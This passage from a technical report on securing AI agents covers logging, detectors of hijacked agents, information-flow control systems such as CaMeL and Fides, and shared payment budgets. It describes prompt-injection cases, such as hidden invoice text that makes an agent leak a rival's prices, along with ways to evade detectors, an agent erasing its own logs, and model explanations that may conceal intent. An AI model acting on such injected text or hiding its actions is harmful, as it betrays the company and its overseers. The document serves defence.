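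| 3 | Clerk, message 8841, contract 104872 | Search contracts for supplier 118250 | Allowed | A rival's price list |
| 4 | Clerk, message 8841, both contracts | Email supplier 104872 | Allowed | Message sent |

Step 3 stands out because the task had nothing to do with supplier 118250. Before that step, the model had read only the clerk's instruction, one email and one contract. An analyst can open the stored copy of message 8841 and find the white text within minutes.

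Agents working on the same request need to pass along a shared trace identifier. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which each of five agents writes its own log, so following one request means joining several logs. A shared identifier would link the entries for that request directly.

### What the common formats cover

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines how software reports its own activity. It records each task as a trace made up of timed steps called spans. Its conventions for generative AI specify what a span should contain when a program calls a model, runs an agent or executes a tool.

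The table compares the fields above with two formats. The OpenTelemetry column follows the April 2026 text of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. The other column uses the agent-event table in Microsoft Sentinel, a commercial SIEM.

| Field | OpenTelemetry | Microsoft Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| User | No field in these spans | Yes |
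| Agent | Name, identifier and version | Name and identifier |
| Model | Yes | Yes |
| Grant | No | No |
| Source of the triggering text | Partly, through an identifier for a data source | No |
| Tool call | Name, with arguments only if someone turns them on | Name, with the original request's details |
| Policy verdict | No | No |
| Result | Only if someone turns it on | Yes |
| Linking identifier | Trace and conversation | Session |

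Developers use OpenTelemetry largely to find slow or broken steps, which probably explains why its conventions include detailed fields for token counts but none for policy decisions. Sentinel's table is meant for security work, but it has no column for policy decisions either. A company can put the missing values in custom fields, but a rule written for those fields won't work on another vendor's logs.

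OpenTelemetry's conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June, still marked them as "Development" and had made no official release there by 21 August.

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common format for events from any security tool, so it is a natural format for a SIEM to convert logs into. Version 1.8.0, dated 16 March 2026, added an AI profile, according to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*. The profile includes an object for a message's context. Tenzir's documentation shows that this object identifies the session and the application or service involved, and distinguishes users, models, tools and agents. The object has no field for a grant, a policy verdict or the source of a text.

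Tool calls fit into OCSF fairly easily because most resemble events it already covers. OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* records an agent's use of a tool as an ordinary API event with extra fields, so existing SIEM rules for API events can process it. The OCSF and OpenTelemetry maintainers have also begun working together, so companies might eventually not need to translate between the two.

### One correlation rule

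The theft in the trace needed outside text, a confidential record and a way to send data out. A posture tool can only report that the agent is capable of combining them. A SIEM can check whether it did so within one task:

```text
For each trace identifier:
  If the agent read text from outside the company,
  and later opened a confidential record,
  and later sent a message outside the company,
  then raise an alert with the text, the record and the recipient.
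```

The rule would catch the theft, but it would also fire for nearly every legitimate invoice, because the agent's job is to read a supplier's email, open that supplier's contract and write back. The clerk's department would get almost 400 alerts a day, and the alert for the theft would look much like the rest.

Requiring that the record belong to somebody other than the recipient removes most of the false matches. Steps 3 and 4 of the trace still match, but so will some honest tasks. The agent may open the wrong contract because two suppliers have similar names, or write to a collection agency that handles a supplier's bills. An analyst can deal with a handful of these each day, and the wrong-contract cases might be worth knowing about anyway.

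The added condition works because every contract has one owner. The rule will produce more false alerts for an assistant that answers questions about company strategy, because "belongs to the recipient" has no clear meaning there.

An attacker can also spread the steps over several tasks. The invoice agent keeps notes on suppliers between sessions, so hidden text could make it write a rival's price in its notes on Monday and mention that price in an email on Thursday. Neither trace contains all three steps. *AI Security Events* (2025), a proposal for reporting such events in a standard form, describes an agent that collects customer data over three days. Each call returns something harmless, but the combined result reveals confidential business information. A rule that covers a week of an agent's activity could find such cases, but it would also produce many more coincidental matches.

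*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) objects to the whole approach because SIEM systems correlate events that have already happened. With agents, the warning sign is often in the incoming text, before the agent has done anything. In the trace, the white text arrived before step 1 ended, and the prices went out at step 4. But catching the text on arrival means recognising it as an attack, which injection filters often fail to do. The correlation rule only has to recognise the actions that followed.

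### Baselines learned from people

Many SIEM products also learn what is normal for each account and flag departures from it. If a clerk usually logs in at about nine from the same city and opens perhaps fifty records a day, logging in at 3 a.m. or opening a thousand records in an hour would raise an alert.

The invoice agent works at 3 a.m. from a cloud server and may open 400 contracts in a day. Checks designed for human users would flag this as a possible break-in. Administrators will probably exempt the agent from these checks, leaving nobody to monitor it.

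The problem is worse if the agent shares the clerk's account, because the baseline then includes the agent's activity. A thief with the clerk's password could read 300 contracts in a night without exceeding it. Comparing an account with its peers doesn't help much either. If the company runs fifty copies of one agent and a new model version makes them all careless in the same way, no copy differs from the others.

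Behavioural baselines may work better for agents with narrow jobs than for people, as long as the baseline describes the job. The invoice agent normally opens one supplier's contracts per invoice, so two is unusual, and simply counting suppliers would have flagged step 3. A new model, tool or set of instructions can suddenly change an agent's normal behaviour, and the company would need to relearn the baseline after each change. The Directorate recommends behavioural baselines for agents but warns that an attacker with a stolen agent identity can evade models that detect unusual behaviour.

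### Tests of detectors on recorded traces

Researchers have trained many detectors to recognise a hijacked agent from its tool calls, and usually report good results. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven such evaluations. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test data, and none of the researchers checked how their detectors would perform if such cases were rare.

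The team then ran its own tests on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent runs in email, banking, web, programming and medical settings. The main test used 831 hijacked runs and 825 harmless ones, 225 of which were hard to tell from attacks. The detectors evaluated each run after it finished. One of them, AlignmentCheck, uses a prompt published by Meta to have a language model check whether each action serves the user's request. The model receives the request and the tool calls but not the tools' output, so it isn't directly exposed to the attacker's text.

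| Detector | What it reads | Hijacked runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Share of alerts that are real if 2% of runs are hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Tool names and simple measures such as output length | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Neural network for sequences | The same, plus the order of the calls | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Word statistics | All text, including the attacker's | 76.3% | 0% | At least 77% |
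| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | Request and tool calls | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Request and tool calls | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

At a 2% attack rate, the logistic regression would raise twelve false alerts for every real one, because of the same base-rate effect that affects injection filters. This is despite scoring a hijacked run higher than a harmless one about 88% of the time, which would look respectable in most papers. A 2% attack rate is also high, and for the invoice agent it would mean eight hijacked invoices a day. At a rate of 0.1%, only one in 250 of this detector's alerts would be real.

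A detector based on word statistics appears to solve the problem because of the way the AgentDrift data was made. Each category of run had its own template, and the strongest sign of a harmless run was the text "2026". When the researchers applied all the detectors they had trained on AgentDrift to recorded runs from AgentDojo, every one did little better than guessing.

AlignmentCheck was not trained on either set, but it performed well on AgentDojo's 2,294 hijacked and 392 harmless runs. With Claude, it flagged 88.3% of the hijacked runs and 3.8% of the harmless ones. If 2% of runs were attacks, about a third of its alerts would be real. With Llama, it flagged 17.3% of the harmless runs, and fewer than one alert in ten would be real at the same attack rate. Both results may overstate AlignmentCheck's accuracy because Meta had used AgentDojo to evaluate the prompt.

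A company whose agents keep changing may also see more false alarms. When the researchers hid the names of all the tools, as if every tool were new, the neural network's false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Hiding some names at random during training, a simple fix, kept the rate at 7% or below. An attacker could also evade the simpler detectors by lengthening the injected text. Adding 1,200 characters cut the logistic regression's detection rate from 77.1% to 3.3% and the neural network's to zero, because both relied on the length of tool outputs. Abbasi and colleagues didn't test whether the longer injections would still work on the agent.

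Detection seems to depend heavily on what the log contains. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared detectors on 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered tool inputs, outputs or both. On a scale where 50% is guessing, detectors that read only metadata, such as tool names and response lengths, scored about 64%, while the best detector that read arguments and responses scored 97.5%. The higher score may be inflated, because the attacked sessions all involved one model and the normal ones came from eight, so a detector could have learned to recognise the model rather than the attack. OpenTelemetry leaves out arguments and results by default, so a company that accepts the defaults may not be logging the data most useful for detection. Zavrak also cites an earlier detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic OpenTelemetry traces, that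 flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

*AgentShield* (2026) gives the agent decoy tools that no legitimate task requires and also checks the arguments of real calls. In 512 attacks on each model, it raised an alarm for 117 of the 129 that succeeded against GPT-4o-mini and for all 125 that succeeded against GPT-5-mini. It raised no alarms in 485 normal runs with GPT-4o-mini, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%, or two or three false alarms a day for the invoice agent. Even so, the rate is far lower than that of any detector in the table except word statistics, which owed its result to the templates in the data. False alarms are rare because an agent processing invoices has no reason to use a decoy. However, an attacker who learns which tools are decoys can avoid them, and one who only wants the agent to send an ordinary-looking email may never need them.

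A company can measure a detector's false alarms by running it on a month of the company's own traces. To measure how many attacks the detector catches, the company has to plant attacks in a test copy of the agent.

### Protecting the log

An agent that can edit the log can erase evidence against itself, as the software-update agent did when an insider asked it to clean up. The Directorate recommends giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete records.

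Administrators can make mistakes or take bribes, so it also helps to make tampering visible. In a hash chain, each record's hash covers the record and the previous hash:

h(n) = H(record n, h(n−1))

If someone alters step 3 of the trace, that step's hash changes, and so does every later hash. The company regularly copies the latest hash to a system with different administrators. Anyone who rewrites the log after that will produce a chain that doesn't match the copy.

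A hash chain proves only that a record hasn't changed since somebody wrote it. If an attacker controls the agent's program, the program can report false values from the start or report nothing. The gateway, the decision point and the finance system should therefore each write their own records. Comparing them can also reveal that the agent, or somebody using its token, has bypassed the gateway, because the finance system will show a payment with no matching gateway call.

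Logs can also carry an attack. Companies increasingly use AI agents to read logs and fix faults, and a log of tool calls includes text that strangers wrote in emails. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes research in which attackers sent requests that left misleading entries in a system's logs. The agents that maintained the system read the entries and compromised their own servers. Cleaning the entries before the agents read them blocked these attacks without affecting normal work. An agent that investigates logs also needs tight limits on what it can do, because the text it reads can't be trusted.

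### How much to keep

Agent logs grow faster than the work they record because the model receives the whole text again in every round, and a program that logs each input stores the same material each time. If a coding agent starts with 20 kilobytes of text and makes 200 tool calls that each add 10 kilobytes, the final text is about 2 megabytes, but the inputs add up to 205 megabytes. Storing each piece once and referring to it afterwards saves about 99% of the space.

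Security teams need to search agent records as well as store them. Greptime (2026) explains that OpenTelemetry stopped recording each message as a separate event because long conversations produced large numbers of small events that were hard to query.

Full records also create a privacy problem. A complete log of the invoice agent would contain every supplier's prices and bank details, and analysts without access to the contract store could read them in the SIEM. OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems with sensitive data store the content elsewhere, under its own access rules, and record only a reference in the trace.

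*Clawed and Dangerous* suggests logging hashes of arguments and outputs instead of the content. A hash lets an investigator confirm that a stored document is the one the agent read, but it can't restore a deleted document. It also hides short values badly. An amount up to €10,000 has only a million possible values, and a laptop can hash them all in about a second to find the match. A hash that also depends on a secret key prevents this.

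The content that helps a detector is what a privacy officer wants deleted. One solution is to run the detector before the content is deleted, keep the full text for a few weeks, and keep the identifiers, hashes and the detector's verdicts for much longer. A company that discovers a theft after six months would still know which contract the agent opened, though perhaps not the text that led it to do so.

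### The model's own explanation

Some models write out their reasoning before they call a tool, and Sentinel's table has columns for it. An analyst looking at step 3 will want to read it. For example, the recorded reasoning might be that the agent opened the second contract to rule out a duplicate supplier record.

That sentence is weak evidence because the model wrote it after reading the white text, which may have specified what reason to give. Even without an attacker, a plausible explanation might not describe what produced the call. The Directorate notes that some AI systems have given false information or concealed their intentions.

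The agent's reasoning can still help an investigation when it suggests that the agent did something wrong. If the agent wrote that it was following a request in the invoice, the analyst knows to check the invoice. If the reasoning mentions only supplier 104872 and the next call concerns 118250, a program can flag the mismatch, and the Directorate recommends checks of this kind. But an analyst shouldn't close a case just because the reasoning gives a good explanation.

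Detectors can work fairly well without the agent's reasoning. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck with the reasoning left blank, and it still flagged about nine in ten of the hijacked AgentDojo runs from the request and the tool calls alone. They didn't test whether including the reasoning would have raised that figure or given an attacker a way to lower it.

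## Information-flow control: tracking which data may influence an action

Hidden text in an invoice made the agent send a rival's prices to the packaging supplier. The policy decision point allowed all four tool calls because the agent may read contracts and email suppliers. No rule covered whether text in an invoice should determine which contract the agent opens or what it writes in an email. Zhou and Zhang point out that access to a document need not include authority to send it.

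Information-flow control labels data by source and sensitivity, and restricts what that data may influence and where it may go. Before each call runs, a program checks the same record of sources that the analyst used to trace the theft afterwards.

### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control is decades older than language models. *SPA* (2026) credits two early models: Bell–LaPadula, which keeps sensitive data from anyone not authorised to receive it, and Biba, which keeps low-trust data from influencing actions that need reliable input. In 1976 Dorothy Denning described such rules with a lattice, an ordering of labels in which any two labels combine into a single label. Later researchers built the approach into experimental operating systems, such as Asbestos (cited in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, 2026) and HiStar (cited in *Conflux*, 2026), and programming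 languages, such as JFlow (cited in *Flowsh*, 2026).

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapted the method to agents at Microsoft. Each piece of data gets an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of permitted readers. If an agent derives z from x and y, then z gets the combined label

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

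The symbol ⊔ stands for the least restrictive label that still respects both. Anything mixed with untrusted data becomes untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read the mixture. For the stolen price list, the labels would be:

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's instruction | Trusted | Anyone |
| Message 8841, the invoice | Untrusted | Accounts staff, supplier 104872 |
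| Rival's contract | Untrusted, because the rival drafted some clauses | Accounts staff, supplier 118250 |
| Email written from all three | Untrusted | Accounts staff |

Two rules use these labels. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision or the arguments. The second allows data to leave only if every recipient is a permitted reader. Supplier 104872 isn't a permitted reader of the email, so the second rule blocks it. Unlike an injection filter, the label check doesn't have to recognise the hidden text as an attack.

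### Endorsement and declassification

Labels only get stricter as data mixes. If the agent's model reads one invoice in the ordinary way, everything it writes afterwards is labeled untrusted, and the first rule would stop it from paying any bills. Companies therefore need controlled exceptions.

Endorsement lets lower-trust data influence a protected decision. For example, a clerk endorses a supplier's new bank account number by calling the supplier on a known phone number and confirming it. Declassification allows restricted data to be released. A purchasing manager might agree to tell a supplier that its bid came third of five but keep the rivals' prices confidential.

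Costa and colleagues also describe a policy that treats a trusted instruction as permission to release data. If the clerk asks the agent to send a price list to an auditor, and no untrusted data has influenced the call, the system can assume that the clerk meant to send it.

### CaMeL: planning before reading the invoice

The agent also needs a way to handle an invoice without letting it influence everything else. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two models, one that plans and one that reads. CaMeL turns this pattern into a complete system. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) credits it to Google DeepMind and contrasts it with two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

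Suppose a criminal imitates the packaging supplier and sends an invoice for €4,800 with a new bank account. The clerk tells the agent to pay supplier 104872's invoice in message 8841. Following the description by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, CaMeL would handle it like this:

1. **Plan.** The planning model sees the clerk's request and the tool descriptions, but not the message. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

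```python
message = read_message(8841)
invoice = extract(message, "amount, bank account, due date")
schedule_payment(supplier=104872, amount=invoice.amount,
                 account=invoice.bank_account, date=invoice.due_date)
```

2. **Read.** The `extract` function passes the message to a second model, which CaMeL keeps in quarantine. This model returns the three values. It has no tools, so hidden text can corrupt its answer but can't make it act.
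3. **Track.** An interpreter runs the program and records which sources each value depends on. The planning model never sees the values.
4. **Check.** Before the payment call runs, the interpreter compares the origin of each argument with the company's policy.

The policy might require the bank account to come from the company's own records, but let the amount and date come from the invoice within the contract's terms:

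| Argument | Depends on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier 104872 | Clerk's request | Accept |
| €4,800 | Message 8841 | Accept, because the contract price is the same |
| Due date | Message 8841 | Accept, because it falls within the agreed terms |
| New bank account | Message 8841 | Refuse |

The interpreter then blocks the payment or prompts the clerk to confirm it. TechSpot's summary of CaMeL mentions both options. The result would be the same if the supplier had really changed banks, because the interpreter tracks only where the number came from.

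A gateway that compares the account with the one on file would also refuse this payment. But that check needs a list of correct values, while an origin check works for values that nobody can list in advance, such as the recipient of a one-off message.

If the invoice also contained hidden instructions to email out other contracts, those instructions would fail earlier, because the program has no call that sends email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that outside data can influence which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add a step.

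The planning model has to write code for results it hasn't seen, so developers must document exactly what each tool returns. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add such descriptions to both of their benchmarks before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

### Fides: hiding text until the agent needs it

The planning model in Fides, a system Costa and colleagues built, chooses one tool call at a time, as an ordinary agent does, instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. When a tool returns data that would make the model's context less trusted, Fides stores the data and shows the model only a variable name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and the policy restricts what it may do next.

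Costa and colleagues suggest a further exception for short answers. If the quarantined model may answer only yes or no, the untrusted text can influence the plan by just one bit, so a policy might let that answer decide a consequential action. They did not test this option. Zhou and Zhang object that one bit can be the entire decision, as when the question is whether someone has approved a confidential draft for release. Similarly, if the clerk has put payments on hold until a dispute ends, and the invoice agent asks whether the supplier's email says it has ended, a "yes" releases €4,800. A yes-or-no answer is too short to carry injected instructions, but it may still come from someone with no right to make the decision.

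The main tests used GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark. The attack counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues believed the benchmark had scored wrongly. The other columns show tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
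| Fides without policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| Fides with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding the data stopped most attacks, and the policies stopped the rest. Hiding the data also let the agent do much of the work that the policies alone would have blocked, except in travel, where GPT-4o often struggled to use the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, Fides's travel score rose from 41% to 68%. In banking, however, Fides completed nearly 50% fewer tasks than the ordinary GPT-4o agent.

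The zeros are partly due to how the researchers chose the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. They gave CaMeL to three agents: a coordinator, one that queries a database and one that sends messages. The user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to also email the data to an outside address.

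The first two agents correctly treated the planted text as data. But the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treats any request as coming from its user. The planning model therefore followed the planted instruction in the summary and added the email to its plan.

The team's remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and a set of hidden variables. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instruction. The variables carry everything derived from tool results, with its labels attached. The interpreter refuses a request if tool results have influenced the instruction.

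They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, running 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past CaMeL on each agent had crossed from one agent to another, as the planted instruction did. Success rates without a defence varied widely between models, with 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5.5, though the researchers warn that GPT-5.5 might not resist attackers who adapt.

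On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. These tests used no data policies, so they measured only whether outside text could change a plan. Policies like the one on bank accounts might prevent agents from completing more tasks.

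### Labels on web pages

A browser agent is harder to protect because a single page may contain a shop's own price, a stranger's review and the user's saved card number. In *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a system from researchers at Microsoft and two European institutes, website operators label these elements in the page's code, and the agent sees variables in place of the review and the card number. Clicking on a site where the user may have an account requires a trusted context. Typing data into a form requires either a trusted context or a site that is allowed to read the data. SPIDES prompts the user about any action that breaks these rules.

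The team built 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. Whenever injected instructions reached the planning model, the test program replaced the model's response with the actions the attacker wanted, so that SPIDES got no credit for a model's own resistance. No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of the five recent models tested.

SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it completed about 86%, compared with 91% for an unprotected agent. Claude Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES than without it, partly because without SPIDES it could see passwords or phishing messages and refused some tasks. The estimated cost per task roughly doubled, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42.

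Both the security and completion figures come from tests with a simulated user who approved every legitimate request and refused every harmful one. SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. Real users will sometimes make the wrong decision, so a company shouldn't expect the security figure to stay at zero.

### Holes in the tracking

A guarantee about data flow holds only if the tracking misses nothing. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in CaMeL's interpreter. The following program adapts one of them to the invoice agent:

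```python
low = True
high = True
if rival_price > 4000:
    low = False
if low:
    high = False
if high:
    email_supplier("Your rival charges more than 4,000 euros")
```

If the rival charges €4,300, the first condition changes `low`, and the interpreter marks `low` as confidential. The program then skips the next assignment, so `high` keeps its original value and public label. The email goes out and reveals something about the price. This happens because CaMeL updates a variable's label only when an assignment runs, and here the secret price determines which assignment is skipped.

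Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into text could cause it to be treated as trusted. The loop that retries failed plans runs outside the tracked interpreter and also leaked data. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal all of it. The planning model writes its program from a trusted request, so an outsider would probably struggle to make it write code that exploits these flaws, but a company that pays for a guarantee shouldn't have to rely on that.

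Peters-Gill and colleagues reply that multi-CaMeL avoids the last leak because it doesn't retry failed plans. They acknowledge that it still misses the dependencies that the interpreter misses. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a simpler language designed for security, because features such as exceptions make strong guarantees difficult.

Garby and colleagues built such a language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label and every step updates it. They proved a property called noninterference and checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. Noninterference means, roughly, that if two runs differ only in data that isn't allowed to affect an observer, the observer sees the same outcomes with the same probabilities. The theorem doesn't cover differences in whether a run finishes.

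They then wrote an agent in LLMbda, named Randori after a judo term for free practice. It tries out its plan on an artificial copy of the bank account, so it can correct errors without reading anything an outsider wrote. The plan can include endorsements, but the agent has to write them before it sees the real data. With GPT-5.2 on 16 banking tasks, each attempted three times, the results were:

| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack |
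|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 66.7% |
| CaMeL with policies | 37.5% |
| Randori, always with policies | 75.0% |

The margin of error is about 20 percentage points or more in each row, so the gap between Randori and CaMeL without policies could be due to chance. The drop with CaMeL's policies on seems real, because it also appeared with a second model.

### False data with a correct label

Across three models, attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs against Randori. Both involved the same task, in which the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, and the agent endorsed whatever the file contained. When Garby and colleagues removed the agent's ability to endorse data, the attack failed, but so did legitimate tasks of the same kind.

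The criminal's invoice would work the same way if the company's policy let the agent endorse the account number. Every label would be accurate and the proof would still hold, but the money would go to the criminal. Garby and colleagues believe flow control cannot prevent such attacks, and report that CaMeL's developers agree. Defences that only isolate instructions do poorly against false data. In the SPIDES tests, an earlier defence called UCM hid untrusted text but let the planning model use short answers about it. UCM stopped every injected instruction, but in six scenarios with false data, attackers succeeded between 43% and 63% of the time.

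False data can also affect which of the plan's permitted steps an agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and describes how a fake button can lead an agent into a dangerous part of its plan. The developers partly address this by checking the screen in more than one way. A later system, COBRA, instead sets limits for each branch before the agent looks at the page. According to *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), it blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attack cases. Such limits could confine the invoice agent's payment branch to registered accounts and contract prices. An outsider could then still trigger a payment at the wrong time, but couldn't choose who receives it.

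The labels can be wrong. On a trusted site, SPIDES treats any element without a label as trusted and public. If an operator forgets to label a new review box, strangers' reviews can steer the agent, and if the operator forgets to label an address, the agent can disclose it. When an operator forgets to list something in a default-deny firewall, the firewall blocks it. Zverev and colleagues argue that labels resemble the accessibility information that many sites already provide, but a missing accessibility tag doesn't expose anyone's data.

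Fides and CaMeL treat both the user and tool descriptions as trusted, so a malicious instruction in a tool description reaches the planning model without an untrusted label. A company using either system still has to review its tools.

### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

These systems block many of the lost tasks on purpose. Costa and colleagues found that several failed banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Garby and colleagues report the same pattern for TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes other researchers who constrain their agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" and consider this a reasonable trade-off for security.

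The invoice agent does mostly predictable work, so it should lose less than a general assistant. It will still have trouble with some ordinary email. A supplier might ask in one message for a corrected purchase order, a copy of a delivery note and a call about the late payment. A plan written before anyone has read the message can't include those steps unless the clerk foresaw them.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, reply that researchers have been making the wrong comparison. A company wouldn't normally let an unprotected agent make payments freely. It would have a person approve each one, so a fair test should count approvals. Their own agent, Prudentia, adds to Fides by telling the planning model about the labels and policies, so that it can look for a route that breaks no rules. With the model o3-mini on AgentDojo, they measured:

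| Agent | Approvals needed across all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, with approval of every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Fides | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

By this measure, flow control lets the agent do more work on its own. The result is convincing for companies that review every consequential action. A company that already lets its agents act without review would mostly notice the tasks that flow control blocks.

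Prudentia can also reduce the number of approvals by asking the user to endorse a whole document. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But if hidden text adds an eleventh item, the endorsement covers that too, and the user isn't asked about it separately. The accounts department would be safer endorsing single values, such as a bank account number that a clerk has confirmed by phone, and leaving the rest of the email untrusted.

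## Approval, shared limits and stopping: controls over a whole task

A clerk who endorses a bank account number or approves a payment decides on a single step. But the clerk's instruction to an agent usually covers a whole task, such as settling the packaging supplier's overdue bills for no more than €5,000 in total. The agent can break that instruction even if its policy allows every step it takes.

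### Two limits of €5,000

Suppose the invoice agent splits this job between two sub-agents, one for each of the supplier's depots, and gives each a limit of €5,000. Each sub-agent pays €5,000. The decision point checks each payment against the limit of the sub-agent making it and correctly allows both, so the supplier receives €10,000.

Limits of €2,500 each would keep the total down, but they would block a €3,000 bill at one depot even if the other depot needed only €1,000. A shared record of the task's total is more flexible. However, if the software reads the total, makes the payment and only then updates the record, both sub-agents can ask at the same moment, find that nobody has spent anything, and pay. The software has to check the total and reserve the money in one indivisible step. In a database, one command can do this:

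```sql
UPDATE task_budget
SET reserved = reserved + 5000
WHERE task = 'packaging-overdue'
  AND spent + reserved + 5000 <= 5000;
```

The database applies changes to the same row one at a time. The first sub-agent's command reserves €5,000. The second sub-agent's command would bring the total to €10,000, so it changes nothing and the decision point refuses the payment. Once the finance system confirms the first payment, the software moves the €5,000 from "reserved" to "spent". If the payment definitely failed, the software releases the money.

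*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) reports a test in which 256 payments competed for a budget that could cover 50. When the caller supplied the current budget figure with each request, the policy engine Cedar let through about 81 payments on average. Peng and Wu's own system, MasuGate, ties the decision to the budget update and let through exactly 50.

A single lock that allows only one payment at a time is equally safe but slower. When each operation took 10 milliseconds, MasuGate completed 86 operations a second and the lock completed 53, because MasuGate delays only operations that share a budget.

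### When a payment times out

Suppose the agent submits a €4,800 payment and gets no reply. The finance system may never have received the request, may still be processing it, or may have paid and lost the reply. The agent may pay twice if it tries again, but the supplier may get nothing if it gives up.

The usual remedy is an operation key, an identifier that stays the same across attempts. If the finance system has already made a payment with that key, it doesn't make it again. The agent's conventional code should create and store the key, because a model may respond to a timeout by changing the arguments, splitting the payment or switching tools. Zhou and Zhang point out that the new attempt may then lack the original identifier.

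The finance system must also reserve the key as soon as the first request arrives. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026) simulated a service that compared new requests only with completed ones. A retry that arrived while the first request was still in progress passed this check, and the service carried out both. Checking the payment's status before retrying can help, but the agent may still pay twice if the service wrongly reports that no payment exists.

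In Retinraj's tests, current models more often left the work undone. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had to complete simulated invoices, tickets and payments exactly once. When the first attempt had never taken effect, they recovered correctly in only 39 of 576 runs. In the others, nothing was sent or paid. The models may have taken "exactly one" to rule out a second attempt. They succeeded in all 576 runs after Retinraj explained that the phrase referred to the final effect and told them to check the status and reuse the key.

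The €4,800 should stay reserved until someone establishes what happened. The approval also has to remain valid for the retry. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026), each user confirmation creates a single lasting record that every retry must use, so one approval can't result in two payments.

### Bounded Agents: remembering earlier actions

A check on single calls also misses forbidden combinations, such as reading a confidential contract and then emailing an outsider. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, tracks these in a signed session record that the model can't edit. The record contains permissions, forbidden combinations and six budgets, including one for irreversible effects and one for the depth of delegation. When an agent delegates work, the system calculates the sub-agent's authority:

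allowed(sub-agent) = allowed(parent) ∩ allowed(role)

forbidden(sub-agent) = forbidden(parent) ∪ forbidden(role)

Any budget the parent has already used also counts against the sub-agent from the start. Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can affect never grows along a chain of delegation. But this proof doesn't limit what two sub-agents can spend in parallel, and none of the six budgets tracks the total euros paid, so the company still needs the shared payment record.

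A second proof shows that no permitted sequence of actions can produce a forbidden outcome. It assumes that the list includes, for each forbidden outcome, at least one pair of actions needed to produce it, that the list stays fixed during the session, and that the system admits actions one at a time.

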